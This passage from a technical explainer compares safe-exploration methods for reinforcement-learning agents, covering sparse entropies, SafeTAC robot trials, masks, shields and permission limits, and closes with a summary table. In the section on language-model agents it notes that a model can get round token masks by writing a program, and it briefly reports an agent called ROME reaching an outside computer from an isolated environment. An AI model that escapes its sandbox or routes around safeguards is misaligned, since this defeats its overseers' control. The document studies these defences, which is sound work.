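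Sparsemax does not protect against the opposite error either. If the agent rates an action at 0.9 when it is really worth −3, it chooses that action 33% of the time under sparsemax, the same as under softmax.

An engineer could restore exploration by adding a few random actions, but this would also restore the risk. AEnt, which leaves unlikely tokens out of a language model's entropy bonus, has a milder form of the same trade-off. Those tokens keep a small softmax probability, so training can still correct the mistake of leaving out a useful token, but the model can also still produce a dangerous one.

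Learning from existing records avoids some of the danger, because the agent doesn't have to try harmful actions itself. Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, use records to train a policy for continuous actions, such as the dose of a medicine. Their policy gives exactly zero probability to doses outside a limited range, whereas a Gaussian policy could in principle choose any dose. This makes training difficult, because the usual method raises the logarithm of the probability of each recorded action, which is minus infinity for actions outside the range. They therefore train a broad policy on the records first, then train the narrow policy to imitate its central part.

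In a simulation of medical treatment, this method scored higher than four others and learned to vary the dose within a narrow band. Most of the other policies spread their doses much more widely and so could give dangerous ones. However, Zhu and colleagues measured safety only through the reward, so a high score does not prove that every dose was safe. A hard limit on the dose also helps only if it is set in the right place.

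### SafeTAC on four robots

In *SafeTAC*, Kim, Heo and Oh combine Tsallis entropy with a limit on the average of the worst costs, like the one in Worst-Case SAC. They argue that Shannon entropy is unsuitable for safe exploration because it makes agents try unnecessary actions, some of which may be irreversible. In simulation, the Point, Car and Doggo robots had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and the wheeled Jackal robot had to avoid obstacles. The table shows total safety violations during training, averaged over five runs. The three SafeTAC versions differ only in the Tsallis parameter q.

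| Robot | SafeTAC, q = 1 (Shannon) | SafeTAC, q = 1.2 | SafeTAC, q = 1.4 | Worst-Case SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 119,000 | 116,000 | 131,000 | 77,000 |
| Car | 59,000 | 61,000 | 80,000 | 33,000 |
| Doggo | 35,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Jackal | 385,000 | 223,000 | 247,000 | 96,000 |

On Jackal, Tsallis entropy with q = 1.2 reduced violations by 42% and raised the score from 4.5 to 8.2. On Point and Car, it made little difference or made things worse. Worst-Case SAC had the fewest violations on every robot but scored much lower on most of them, apparently because it was too cautious to finish the tasks.

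Kim and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Jackal robot for ten episodes each. SafeTAC never collided and had the highest reward, 21.4. Worst-Case SAC never entered a hazardous area, but its reward was only 1.9. Constrained policy optimization, an older method that limits only the average cost, collided in eight of ten episodes. Ten episodes are too few to say much about rare collisions.

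These results are weak evidence for ruling actions out completely, because SafeTAC never does so. In theory, Tsallis entropy with q above 1 can give some actions zero probability, but SafeTAC's policy is built from Gaussian curves, which give every action some probability density. The benefit on Jackal must have come from making bad actions rarer.

### Permission limits for language-model agents

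All of these tests involve games, robots or simulated patients. Masking individual tokens is a weak safeguard for a language model, because the model can write the same harmful command in many ways. If engineers block the token for a delete command, the model can still write a short program that deletes files.

Like a shield, a checker could read each finished command before the computer runs it and replace or refuse the harmful ones. It would need a rule that covers every form of the harmful command. It would also need to predict accurately what each command will do, and predicting the effect of an arbitrary program is much harder than predicting the level of a water tank.

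Removing the agent's access is simpler. If its account has no permission to change the backups, commands to delete them will fail, whatever the sampling temperature. Engineers then have to protect the permission system instead of predicting the model's output. That still takes care. The ROME agent, for example, opened a connection to an outside computer from an environment meant to be isolated.

### The fixes side by side

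The table compares these methods with the fixes from earlier sections. Each guarantee holds only if the designer has the knowledge listed in the next column.

| Fix | What it guarantees | What the designer must know | What it costs | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger penalties | Each fatal action has a probability of at most delta under the best policy | What counts as failure, and how much reward the agent could gain by failing | Very large penalties can make training unstable | Proof for small, predictable tasks |
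| Lower or state-dependent alpha | No fixed limit, but fewer random slips and less distortion of values | Where entropy misleads the agent | Less exploration, and smaller safety margins | SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the quadrotor's losses |
| Executing the mode | No random slips, and no failures if the penalty was large enough | The same as for penalties | No variety, and no protection during training | Proof for small tasks; pendulum tests with noise |
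| Cost and tail constraints | Average cost, or the average of the worst outcomes, stays below a limit | A signal that marks every unsafe step | Lower returns, and violations while the agent learns | Worst-Case SAC reduced the average of the worst 10% of costs from 56.5 to 14.3 |
| Pessimistic reference policy | Actions the trusted person would never take stay at zero | A trustworthy person to ask, and a list of hypotheses that includes the correct one | Requests for help, and results close to human level | Proof only |
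| Masks and shields | Masked actions never happen; a classical shield's rule is never broken | The forbidden actions in each state, or a rule and a sound model | Work to build them, some good actions blocked, and dependence after training | Masks worked on four game maps where penalties worked on one |
| Sparse entropies | Actions rated far enough below the best have zero probability | Accurate values for every action | Mistaken zeros may never be corrected | 42% fewer violations on one of four robots, from a version without exact zeros |
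| Truncated or gated decoding | Truncation excludes unlikely tokens; gating keeps the greedy refusals it recognizes | A cutoff, or a list of refusal openings | Less variety, and the greedy answer's mistakes remain | Gating preserved 98.3% of refusals at T = 2, up from 91.9% |

### Which fixes work together

Masks and shields work well with an entropy bonus, since the agent can explore as randomly as the designer likes among the permitted actions. Adding a penalty for proposing forbidden actions makes the agent less likely to choose them if the mask or shield fails. After training, the agent can always take its most probable permitted action, which removes random slips with little loss of performance if its behaviour does not need to vary.

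Some safeguards also make up for each other's weaknesses during learning. Yang and colleagues combined a cost constraint with a KL penalty towards a cautious guide, because the constraint alone may be unsafe until the agent has learned what is costly. An engineer could similarly delay using a sparse entropy, training with Shannon entropy in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, and switching to sparsemax once the value estimates are reliable.

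Some safety aims conflict. Lowering the entropy coefficient alpha makes random slips rarer but gives the agent less incentive to keep away from places where a slip would be catastrophic. Letting the agent explore beyond a shield's limits improves the shield's estimates but gives up its safety guarantee.

Most of the fixes in the table offer little protection against a danger nobody knows about. Designers cannot penalize, mask or write a rule against something they have not thought of, and a cost signal or a sparse entropy works only after the agent has learned that the action is bad. Lowering alpha, executing the mode and restricting the decoding make unusual actions rarer, but none helps if the dangerous action is the agent's first choice.

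A pessimistic reference policy can exclude unknown dangers, provided that the trusted person avoids them. A mask can also exclude them if it lists the permitted actions instead of the forbidden ones. Suppose an agent could use 1,000 commands and reviewers approve 50. The agent can explore those 50 but never runs the other 950, so it avoids any hidden dangers among them. But it also cannot discover anything useful among the 950, and it could still combine approved commands into a harmful sequence. Engineers can recover some of the lost exploration by testing more commands in a sealed copy of the system and approving those that prove harmless.
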